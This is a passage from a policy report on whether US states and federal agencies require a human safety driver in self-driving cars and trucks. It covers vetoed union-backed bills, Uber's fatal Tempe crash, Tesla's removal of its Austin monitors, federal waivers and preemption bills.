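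Opponents reply that humans are the main danger. Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, cites NHTSA's finding that human error or misbehaviour is a critical factor in more than 90 percent of crashes. Polis made a similar argument in both years. After the second veto, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported his view that the bill would block technology that could make the roads safer.

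The 90 percent figure describes vehicles that humans drive, not the crash rate of automated trucks, which will make errors of their own. Under these bills, the ADS would still have driven the truck, with a person there to correct it, so the safety benefits of automation would have remained available. Those benefits would be lost only if having to pay for a driver as well as the technology kept companies from deploying the trucks. That is a reasonable prediction, but it makes the safety objection depend on the cost objection.

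A better reply to the union is that supervising a machine is hard, as Uber's fatal 2018 crash showed, and hours of uneventful highway driving are likely to dull anyone's attention. This is a reason not to rely on a human to catch every sudden error, but it is a much weaker objection to having someone in the cab who can move a truck that has already broken down.

Experience so far cannot settle the matter. Moura noted that crashes involving heavy automated trucks are even rarer than those involving robotaxis, and that trucks build up mileage much faster, so the two fleets' crash rates per mile are not comparable. He recommended watching for early warning signs instead of waiting for crashes. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 85 percent of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks. The Teamsters cite another poll in which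 four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. Both groups have a stake in the issue, but the majorities are too large to be explained by somewhat slanted questions.

### The jobs argument

The Teamsters openly want to protect drivers' livelihoods. In their complaint, they say self-driving trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed truck drivers in California. The DMV said in 2025 that its rules were unlikely to eliminate any jobs in the state. Chris Spear, president of the American Trucking Associations, told Congress in 2023 that autonomous trucks would not displace drivers.

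Neither forecast is convincing. The union's figure is closer to an upper limit, since it appears to cover almost every such driver in the state, including those who haul fuel, chemicals, oversized loads and furniture, which the DMV's rules still reserve for human drivers. The DMV's claim is plausible for the first year or so, when each test truck must carry a safety driver. Over a longer period, it is hard to reconcile with the industry's business plan, in which much of the saving comes from removing the driver.

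For a trucking company, that saving goes beyond wages. A truck driver may drive for only 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, or 550 miles at 50 miles an hour. Aurora has shown that it can run a truck 1,000 miles without a driver. If the limit on hours also applied to a person who only monitors the ADS, a truck on such a route would have to stop for the night or carry a second person. A human-presence rule could therefore remove much of the advantage of driving without rest stops, which gives trucking companies an even stronger reason than robotaxi companies to oppose one.

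R Street argues that the Teamsters should adapt, as they did in the early twentieth century, when their members drove horse-drawn wagons. The union organised car and truck drivers, retrained its members and helped write the new rules of the road. But motor trucks still needed drivers, unlike driverless ones. Driverless trucks do create work in maintenance, depots and remote support, though the drivers who lose their jobs may not get that work.

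Whether a state should protect those jobs by law is a political question, but a human-presence rule is an awkward way to do it. A safety rule should end when the evidence allows, but supporters who want to protect jobs have reason to keep extending it whatever the evidence shows. AB 316 combined the two purposes by calling for a DMV report on both safety and jobs. Opponents could then call the safety case a pretext, as R Street did with the lawsuit. Mixed motives do not make the safety case wrong, however, and these bills would probably not have got as far without the union.

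### Large majorities, stopped by two governors

| Bill | Lower house | Upper house | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | 69–4 | 36–2 | Vetoed, September 2023 |
| California AB 2286 | Passed | Passed | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California AB 33 | 57–7 | No floor vote | Inactive file, September 2025 |
| Colorado HB25-1122 | 55–9 | 27–8 | Vetoed, May 2025 |
| Colorado HB26-1286 | 59–4 | 27–8 | Vetoed, May 2026 |

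In both states a two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto. AB 316 and the two Colorado bills all passed by more than that, but neither legislature overrode any of the vetoes. Colorado's had finished its session by the time Polis acted, so it could not respond. In California, Democrats would have had to defy a governor of their own party, which is a much bigger step than voting for a popular bill. Some legislators may also have voted yes because they expected a veto and could please the union without the bill becoming law. This is more plausible for the later votes than for the first, in 2023, when nobody knew what Newsom would do.

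The majorities show that commercial pressure had not swayed the legislatures. Technology companies and business groups lobbied against AB 316, but only 6 of California's 120 legislators voted no. In Colorado, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) wrote to a Senate committee the day before the final vote, and the bill passed by the same margin as the year before. But in each state the industry needed to convince only the governor, who could veto the bill.

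It is less clear that lobbying convinced the governors. Polis sided with the technology industry in at least five of his 12 vetoes in 2026, so his decision on trucks fits a general reluctance to regulate new technology. Each governor also had reason to object because the bills would have taken a decision away from agencies under his control. Still, both justified their vetoes partly by comparison with other states, and neither relied on a record of automated trucks performing safely. Competition between states therefore explains the vetoes better than proof of safety does.

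The vetoes left driverless trucks legal in Colorado but banned in California. California still required a human to drive every heavy truck for more than two years after Newsom rejected a human-presence rule, until the DMV ended the ban by changing its own regulation. The truck companies needed only the DMV to act, while supporters of a human in the cab had needed both houses of the legislature and the governor to get their rule into law.

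Both governors leave office in January 2027. *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that driverless trucks became a test for Democrats seeking union support in the race to succeed Newsom. The Teamsters say that one of them, Xavier Becerra, committed to reversing the DMV's truck rules if elected. He won in November 2026. A week later, Miller and Kuang (2026), in *‘Becerra era’*, reported that he had since avoided specific policies and promised to work closely with the Legislature. Business interests also helped him win. The Miami Herald reported that the California Chamber of Commerce helped fund efforts to boost him or attack a rival.

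Becerra could keep the pledge by signing a new version of AB 316, telling the DMV to start another rulemaking, or having the state settle the Teamsters' lawsuit. Wolf argues that because experts and interested parties worked on the rules for so many years, anyone who wants to undo them should have to show what is wrong with them. A new rulemaking could also take as long as the last one, and that delay would favour the truck companies, because by then some of them may have completed their 500,000 miles and asked to take the driver out.

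## Arizona and Texas: states that competed by not requiring a driver

Newsom and Polis both compared their states with more permissive ones when they vetoed bills to keep a human in the cab. Arizona and Texas were among the most permissive. Neither state has written a rule requiring a person inside a self-driving vehicle, and Arizona's officials advertised their light rules to attract companies.

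### Arizona's two executive orders

Governor Doug Ducey's first order, in August 2015, required human oversight, but only loosely. A licensed employee, contractor or other authorised person had to "monitor and operate" the vehicle, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, explains in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that this person could be inside or outside the vehicle but had to direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply before testing.

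Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016 after California revoked their registrations. Uber had been running them in San Francisco without the test permit that California required. The cars had drivers, so the dispute was over the permit. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), published on 22 December, called Arizona an ideal place to test partly because "there are no special permits or licensing required".

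In his second order, on 1 March 2018, Ducey made explicit that a self-driving car needed nobody behind the wheel. California had announced its own driverless rules a few days earlier. Randazzo's *Gov. Ducey* (2018) described the order as a move to keep Arizona the most permissive state, and noted that Waymo was already running cars there with no one at the wheel. Ducey said that policies must adapt "to remain competitive in today's economy", according to a news article reposted in techyes' *Arizona self driving car governor executive order*.

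A company running vehicles with nobody on board now had to tell the transport department in writing that they met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and satisfied registration, licensing and insurance rules. It could send this statement up to 60 days after testing began, and the department had no process for checking it. The order added conditions for driverless cars, so a Phoenix newspaper article, Voice Media Group's *New Rules*, was partly right to present it as the end of unfettered testing. But the NTSB's list of those conditions does not include a human overseer, even a remote one. The loose 2015 mandate appears to have lasted about two and a half years.

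A company that kept a person in the car did not have to file anything. Uber always had someone on board, so it never sent Arizona a statement or an application. The state in effect accepted the safety driver as a sufficient safeguard without asking what the driver did.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

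The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second after such a detection, to avoid violent stops after false alarms and to let the driver take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

The design therefore depended on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. This time she looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

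Uber had already removed two other safeguards. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second employee in the passenger seat to log events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, saying this let it run more test cars. It also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

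As of November 2019, prosecutors had not decided whether to charge the driver (Insurance Journal, 2019). They later charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the NTSB found that the company's poor safety culture contributed to the crash.

### What the safety driver delivered

No law required Uber to put a driver in the car, but a typical law requiring one would not have helped. The driver had a valid licence and three weeks of training, and had completed the test route 73 times with the automated driving system engaged. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out her licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

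Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. It regarded her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to watch a system less closely when it seldom fails.

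When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two employees in each car. A new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds, and nobody could sit in the driver's seat for more than four hours of a shift. At $35 an hour each, two people cost $70 per vehicle-hour, not counting the supervisor. Effective human oversight may therefore cost at least twice as much as oversight that only satisfies a rule, so companies have a reason to spend less on it even where the law requires a driver.

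Arizona punished Uber but left its competitors free to carry on, as California did with Cruise. Eight days after the crash, Ducey had the transport department suspend Uber's testing, which Uber had already stopped. In October 2018 he set up an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and advise on policy. But the NTSB found in November 2019 that any other company could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. It recommended that the state require an application, including a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and have experts review it. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the 2018 order into statute, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

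### Texas bars cities from regulating, then creates a state authorisation

In 2017, Texas passed Senate Bill 2205 (SB 2205), which allowed a vehicle to drive itself with or without a human on board and required no licensed human operator while the ADS was engaged. It also barred state agencies and cities from regulating automated driving. A 2021 law exempted vehicles that only an ADS can drive from equipment rules meant for human drivers, according to TxDOT's *Current Texas laws*.

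The ban on local rules matters because cities bear much of the disruption. In spring 2026, a Waymo car tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way and another drove into floodwater in San Antonio, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Neither city could have responded by requiring a safety driver. Austin publishes a dashboard of incidents involving automated vehicles, but Houston does not.

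Senate Bill 2807 (SB 2807), passed in 2025, gave the state some control. Its official statement of purpose deals only with trucking companies and their independent contractors, which suggests that legislators added the driverless provisions along the way. The Texas Senate Research Center's bill analysis (2025) sets out what changed:

| Matter | SB 2205 (2017) | SB 2807 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed human driver | Not needed while the ADS drives | Not needed while the ADS drives |
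| State permission | None | Authorisation for commercial trips without a human driver |
| Safe stop after a failure | Not a condition | Vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition |
| Emergency services | No plan | Company must file a plan for dealing with its vehicles |
| Rules by state agencies | Barred | Allowed, unless they discriminate against automated vehicles |
| Rules by cities | Barred | Barred |

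The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles could enforce the authorisation requirement from 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Operating without authorisation is a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence. But the department must approve any application whose paperwork complies with its rules. The law does not require test miles, a safety case or a remote operator, and authorisations do not expire.

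The department can suspend a company at once for failing to update its documents, but acting against a dangerous vehicle takes longer. The department must first find that the vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, and then give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem and certify that it has done so. It can suspend the authorisation or restrict the vehicle's operation only if the company fails to do this, and the company can ask for a review before the decision takes effect. If the company then requests a hearing and the state does not hold it within 60 days of the final decision, the authorisation is automatically reinstated.

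SB 2807 did tighten the rules in Texas, which previously had no permit that the state could withdraw. But the legislature had now regulated driverless vehicles twice in eight years without giving humans any role in supervising them.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service shows how long a company may keep a human on board when no law requires it. It began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

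Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, at first from only a few cars, and by August the removal looked complete. A volunteer tracking project logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks and found no monitor on any of them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Two days before Bonk's report, a passenger filmed a driverless Tesla going through a line of plastic bollards, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*.

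Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, presented the first rides without monitors as an engineering success and congratulated the company's AI team. In July, when investors were uneasy about the slow rollout, he told them that safety was the "constraint" on growth, according to a columnist quoted in *More On Robotaxis* (2026). Tesla's gradual removal of the monitors is consistent with that explanation. The investors' unease also put commercial pressure on Tesla, which alone decided how much evidence of safety was enough.

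The same month, Tesla's AI chief said its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The word "notable" matters because federal reports record crashes by Tesla's driverless cars. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counted 24, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One of them put someone in hospital. Tesla's cars had another 19 crashes with monitors on board.

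The crash rate of Tesla's driverless cars probably fell slightly after the July statement, although the newsletter treats the later months as a deterioration. The cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, and about four-fifths of those miles came after the statement, along with at most three-quarters of the crashes. Overall, they crashed about once every 80,000 miles. Electrek put Waymo's rate at about one crash every 98,600 miles, over more than 125 million miles, but the comparison is rough because the cities and periods differ. The tally gives no mileage for Tesla's monitored cars, so it cannot show whether removing the monitors made crashes more frequent.

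Humans still sometimes drove the cars remotely. A remote driver was steering the Tesla in five of the 43 crashes, and in four of those the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver steering in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Texas law does not require companies to use remote drivers or to train them to any particular standard.

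On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November, reports had linked Cybercabs to eight crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). If Texas wanted safety drivers in these cars, Tesla would have to add controls.

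In November 2026 Tesla still could not offer paid driverless rides in California, although it had removed its human monitors in Austin with much the same technology. California's rule made a practical difference, whether or not it improved safety.

### Did competition loosen the rules elsewhere?

Arizona officials clearly meant to compete. Ducey's remarks and the welcome for Uber show this, and the announcement of the 2018 order also mentioned advancing the state's position as a national leader, according to Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey updates autonomous vehicle executive order*. It is harder to establish whether Arizona's efforts changed the rules in other states.

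California formally proposed allowing driverless testing three months after Uber left, but Uber's departure cannot have caused the change of policy, though it may have added urgency. The state's DMV had already set out a path to driverless permits earlier in 2016, while Uber was still preparing its San Francisco tests. The evidence that other states influenced California is stronger for trucks, since Newsom cited other states' rules in his second veto message.

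Strict rules did not deter companies that only wanted to test. By January 2019, California had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver, according to the NTSB. Pennsylvania required a driver inside every vehicle at the time, yet six companies were testing there. All six used two people per car, and all had obtained a state permit even though it was voluntary. Pennsylvania officials said companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. But Uber had its self-driving headquarters in Pittsburgh, so engineers and offices may have mattered more than the rules.

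Permissive rules offered a clearer advantage for driverless operation. Waymo was running cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel before March 2018. It obtained a permit for driverless tests in California later that year but had not begun them when the NTSB reported in November 2019. A driver requirement added only a modest cost for a company still developing its software, but it gave a company ready to sell driverless rides more reason to operate in another state.

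One state's leniency can also lead another to adopt stricter rules. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their July 2018 testing guidance, which included measures against driver fatigue and inattention. Permissive states have since added rules too. Arizona, three other states and the District of Columbia enacted new legislation on driverless vehicles in 2025, according to Fitzgerald's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules*. Competition has not stopped states from regulating, but the new rules in Texas cover permits, paperwork and emergency plans and do not require a human driver.

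## Federal law: exemptions from driver-based rules and attempts to override the states

California, Arizona and Texas could treat the safety driver so differently because federal law leaves the regulation of drivers to the states. NHTSA regulates the design of vehicles and their equipment, while the states license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic laws. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, by the lawyer Fischer (2026), describes this division as the Department of Transportation's long-standing position. Trucking is a partial exception because the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), another agency in the department, regulates interstate trucking, including how long a driver may work and what the driver must do after a breakdown.

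This division is hard to apply to self-driving vehicles because the driver becomes part of the vehicle. An ADS is equipment, which suggests federal control, but it does the work of a licensed driver, which suggests state control. Federal law already bars a state from setting a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. But NHTSA has no standard for how well an ADS must drive, so states have been free to set conditions such as California's test mileage.

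### Vehicle standards that assume a driver

No federal rule requires a human on board a self-driving car. However, federal officials wrote many of their rules when every vehicle had a driver. Some of these rules act as hidden oversight mandates, because a company cannot comply without keeping a human, or at least a place for one. Covington (2026) lists several that NHTSA proposed to change in the first half of 2026:

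| Federal vehicle standard | What it takes for granted | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| 102, gear display | A driver who needs to see the gear position | Exempt vehicles without manual controls |
| 103 and 104, windscreen defrosting and wiping | A driver who looks through the windscreen | Exempt vehicles without manual controls |
| 110, tyre information | A "driver's side" on which to put the label | Allow the left side or another approved place |
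| 135, brakes | A hand or foot to work the brake | Drop the hand or foot control if no human will ever drive |

Cars with a steering wheel and a brake pedal can still operate without a human driver, like Waymo's, which carry passengers with the driver's seat empty. But the controls keep human driving possible, so California's DMV could order safety drivers back into Waymo's cars at short notice. A safety driver would be unable to drive a vehicle without controls.

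A manufacturer that wants to leave out the controls can apply for an exemption under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations. NHTSA must generally find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that met the standard. These exemptions are temporary, and the law caps the number of vehicles they can cover.

Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. Its existing exemption, under a separate programme, did not let it charge for rides. NHTSA received more than a hundred comments. Industry groups, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several organisations for blind and disabled people supported Zoox, while labour unions were critical. NHTSA approved the application at the end of July 2026, the first time it had allowed paid robotaxis without manual controls, according to Claims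 Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

That cap is unlikely to limit Zoox at first, since it allows 5,000 vehicles over the two years and Waymo had about 3,000 in February 2026. It matters more to a carmaker that plans mass production. The cap also applies only to exemptions. If NHTSA changes the standards themselves to allow vehicles without a brake pedal, their makers will not need an exemption for that feature.

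In its brake proposal, NHTSA described whether an ADS brakes when it should as "an independent question". Separating the two is sensible engineering, since a car can have excellent brakes and software that fails to use them when it should. State licensing covers a human driver's judgement, but no federal standard yet covers the equivalent decisions by software. Removing the pedal therefore ends one safeguard before NHTSA has put another in place.

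### Warning triangles and the empty cab

Heavy trucks face a more direct obstacle. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) requires the driver of a truck that stops on a road or its shoulder to switch on the hazard lights. Within ten minutes, the driver must also place three reflective triangles or at least six flares at specified points around the truck.

A truck with nobody on board cannot do this. If FMCSA accepted someone other than the driver, a company might station crews along the route. A crew driving at 60 miles an hour could reach a truck at most 10 miles away in either direction within ten minutes, so a 1,000-mile route would need at least 50 crews on duty whenever trucks were running.

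In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked FMCSA to let driverless trucks use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead of warning triangles, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. FMCSA refused in December 2024. It objected that the request covered unspecified companies, equipment and vehicles, that bends and hills could hide a beacon fixed to the cab, and that Waymo and Aurora had proposed no adequate monitoring. In five of the eight scenarios in Aurora's own road study, a smaller share of passing drivers responded to the beacons than to triangles.

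Aurora challenged the refusal in court in January 2025 and dropped the case that October, the same month FMCSA gave it a three-month waiver. The agency was to reissue the waiver unless Aurora broke the terms or a safety problem emerged, according to FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025). FMCSA had renewed it three times by July 2026. Other companies can use the waiver if they notify the agency and certify that they meet its conditions, and Kodiak has done so.

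In an April 2026 letter to Aurora, FMCSA (2026) explained why it had changed its mind. The waiver is narrower than the original request. Trucks must run mainly on interstate highways, where sharp bends and crests are less common, and may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. The beacons must meet fixed specifications and have a backup power source, and companies must report how the beacons perform. These conditions address most of the 2024 objections.

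The research had not changed, however. Both studies that Aurora relied on date from 2022, but FMCSA now read the road study more favourably. It stressed that beacons drew more responses than triangles overall, and that the difference on straight roads was less than 0.4 percent. It also noted that researchers have never settled whether triangles themselves improve safety, which is a fair reason not to demand better evidence for beacons than exists for triangles. But a new administration had taken office between the two decisions, and FMCSA's reasons included promoting innovation and enabling commercial deployment. Narrower terms and a friendlier government probably both contributed to the different outcome.

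Experience under the waiver adds little evidence about the beacons' safety. During the first three months, 34 Aurora trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles, and none was in a collision while stopped with its beacons on. But the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total, which is far too short a time to measure the risk of a rare crash.

FMCSA's use of waivers to give this permission is also questionable. The agency may grant a waiver of up to three months for "nonemergency and unique events". It called driverless trucking unique because no truck had previously operated without a driver who could put out warning devices. That reasoning was harder to defend by the fourth consecutive waiver, when Aurora planned to have more than 200 automated trucks by the end of the year. A longer exemption requires public comment, and FMCSA did not invite comments on Aurora's request for a five-year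 exemption until six months after the first waiver began. Aurora expects that its fleet could grow to thousands of trucks in those five years.

A business partner can also insist on a human in the vehicle when no law requires one. In May 2025, shortly after Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said the observer was not needed for safety and would not drive. Paccar had its own reputation to protect, and perhaps its own liability to limit, so commercial pressure can sometimes favour keeping a human in the cab. But the two companies can agree to end such an arrangement at any time.

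### The SELF DRIVE bills and the power to override a state

Exemptions and waivers remove federal obstacles to driverless operation but do not affect state laws that require a driver. To override those laws, the industry has sought preemption from Congress.

Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced similar bills in 2017, 2020 and 2021 without success, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The 2017 bill, the first SELF DRIVE Act, got furthest. It would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving vehicles and raised the exemption cap in stages to 100,000 a year. The House passed it by voice vote, but the Senate never voted on its own version. The 2021 bill did not get out of committee.

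Latta introduced the latest version, H.R. 7390, in February 2026. An industry group representing Waymo and carmakers pushed for it and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). At a January hearing on a draft, Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, applied the argument about competition between US states to nations, saying that other countries were racing to dominate the technology and that America had to lead.

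A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Dingell, who had helped write the draft, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Opponents were concerned about preemption and weak data-reporting requirements. In 2017, the House had passed a preemption bill without a recorded vote. By 2026, robotaxis were blocking streets, and members had heard about Waymo's cars stopping during the San Francisco power cut.

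The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would override any state law that "prohibits in whole or in part" a manufacturer from making or selling an ADS or a vehicle equipped with one, or introducing it into interstate commerce. The manufacturer must have developed a safety case. States would keep authority over a list of matters that includes traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, congestion and insurance, but not driver licensing.

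It is unclear whether a human-presence rule would survive this clause. A state could argue that its rule does not ban any sale, because a company may still buy the vehicle and use it with a licensed person in the driver's seat. It could also argue that a rule about how people use vehicles on the road is a traffic law. Adam Raviv, a lawyer at the firm Sidley, thought the January draft might leave room for state rules on vehicles already in use.

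A manufacturer could reply that a ban "in part" is enough. A state that requires a driver who can take control has in effect banned Zoox's robotaxi, which has no manual controls. Robotaxi companies also tend to run their vehicles rather than sell them, so a restriction on use shuts them out of the market just as a ban on sales would. The manufacturer probably has the better argument only when the car has no steering wheel. If courts agreed, a company could strengthen its case against a driver requirement by designing vehicles without controls.

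An earlier U.S. House draft, dated 5 January 2026, contained a bracketed line that treated the ADS as the driver whenever it was engaged. If that line had become law, a company might have argued that its software satisfied a state rule requiring "a driver". The bill as introduced omits the line.

The safety case is a weak condition for overriding a state, because a state rule could give way before any regulator had read the document. The manufacturer would have to write a safety case and provide it to NHTSA on request, but NHTSA would not have to approve it before the vehicle went on sale. Michael Brooks, who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called it "problematic" that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. California's DMV, by contrast, must assess a company's safety case before granting a deployment permit.

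H.R. 7390 would also stop states from requiring manufacturers to send them reports of the more serious crashes. States could get the information from a new federal database, but manufacturers would generally have 30 days to report. California did not introduce its own crash reports for commercially deployed vehicles until April 2026. Without those reports, the DMV would find it harder to decide quickly whether a company's cars needed drivers again.

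The bill would prevent federal standards from requiring driver controls in a passenger vehicle designed only for driverless operation, as long as someone inside could order it to stop safely and then get out. That order would be the only form of human control left on board, and the passenger would need no licence or training to give it.

### The BUILD America 250 Act

On 22 May 2026, another House committee, Transportation and Infrastructure, approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill with narrower provisions on automation. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, these provisions apply to any vehicle that weighs 10,001 pounds or more, carries many passengers or transports hazardous materials. Manufacturers would have to certify a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one driven by a human, whereas H.R. 7390 would require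 only that a vehicle present no unreasonable risk.

The bill would not override state truck rules directly. It would extend an existing power in section 31141 of title 49 of the United States Code, making clear that it covers automated trucks. Under that section, the Department of Transportation can set aside a state safety rule that goes further than the federal one if the rule meets any one of three tests:

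- It has no safety benefit.
- It is incompatible with the federal regulation.
- It would place an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce.

If Colorado's governor had signed HB26-1286, FMCSA could have used this power against the state's requirement for a driver in the cab. It would probably have relied on the rule's burden on commerce, since a driverless truck arriving from another state would have had to stop at the border to pick up a driver. It would have struggled to show that the rule had no safety benefit, because a person in the cab can help a stranded truck. FMCSA would also have needed a federal regulation to compare with Colorado's rule, and it is still developing its rules for driverless trucks.

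Section 31141 is slow to use because only the department can decide to override a state rule, and it must do so through an administrative proceeding. A trucking company cannot use the section to sue a state. FMCSA has seldom used this power. In the best-known case, in 2018, it overrode California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truck drivers. A federal appeals court upheld that decision by deferring to the agency's reading of the statute, but the Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference. Even so, FMCSA could use the power much more often if it were determined to allow driverless trucks on the roads.

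The same bill would require a human operator on board vehicles used mainly to transport minors, such as school buses, and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. Safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants would need a commercial driver's licence. Limits on working hours would cover safety drivers and some remote staff. Remote staff would have to be in the United States, a condition that Sidley links to concerns raised at a Senate hearing.

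Sidley questions the exclusion of school buses and hazardous cargo from driverless operation. If a manufacturer must prove that its system is at least as safe as a human driver, the exclusion might make these vehicles less safe. But an ADS could apparently still do the driving with a human on board, as under the California and Colorado truck bills. An adult on a school bus also looks after the children, and someone has to respond if a tanker leaks.

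Covington reports that industry largely supported the bill. The human-presence rule would restrict truck companies little for now, because FMCSA's waiver and California's new regulations already keep driverless trucks from carrying hazardous materials. In exchange, the bill would permanently allow cab-mounted beacons and give the companies a federal agency that could challenge state rules on their behalf. This compromise may not last once automated trucks are common. The department's hazardous materials agency has already asked for comments on adapting its rules to automated transport.

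### After the 2026 elections

Neither bill appears to have become law before the November 2026 elections. In the summer of 2026, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reported that the House committee had left the SELF DRIVE Act out of the BUILD bill. The think tank thought Congress was unlikely to pass a federal framework for passenger vehicles that session. Members facing an election had little to gain from a vote, and neither party had a settled position on jobs or preemption. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

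The Transportation Department's national strategy, published on 3 September 2026, leaves the gap open. As Lockridge (2026) points out in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, it changes no regulations and gives driverless trucks no general right to operate nationwide. It mostly collects work already planned or under way, including FMCSA's rules for driverless trucks, new guidance on remote operation and the first minimum standards for how competently an ADS drives. It leaves the division between federal and state powers unchanged.

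The department did want more power over the states. Six weeks earlier, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had asked Congress to lift the caps on deployment and create a voluntary pilot programme "with preemptive authority". In June, NHTSA had withdrawn an earlier proposal for a voluntary programme, partly because industry comments suggested that few companies would join. Protection from state laws would give companies a strong reason to join. The strategy's restraint therefore probably reflects the limits of the department's legal powers more than any preference for state control.

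The planned standards for ADS competence could eventually limit states' power to regulate, even without a new preemption law. Once a federal standard covers an aspect of ADS performance, states can no longer apply a different standard to it. That could override parts of California's safety case review, but it is less likely to override a rule about who must be in the vehicle, which concerns people more than performance. In September 2026, NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice, the first formal step towards such a standard. Zoox has federal permission to sell rides in a vehicle without controls but still cannot do so in a state that requires a driver at the wheel.

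## New York, Boston and Minneapolis: where a driver is still required or newly proposed

New York is one of the states where Zoox could not operate without a driver. Section 1226 of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law requires drivers to keep at least one hand, or a prosthetic device, on the steering mechanism while the vehicle is moving. Legislators wrote the rule for ordinary motorists long before companies tested self-driving cars on public roads, but like the federal rule on warning triangles, it had the unintended effect of requiring human oversight of those cars.

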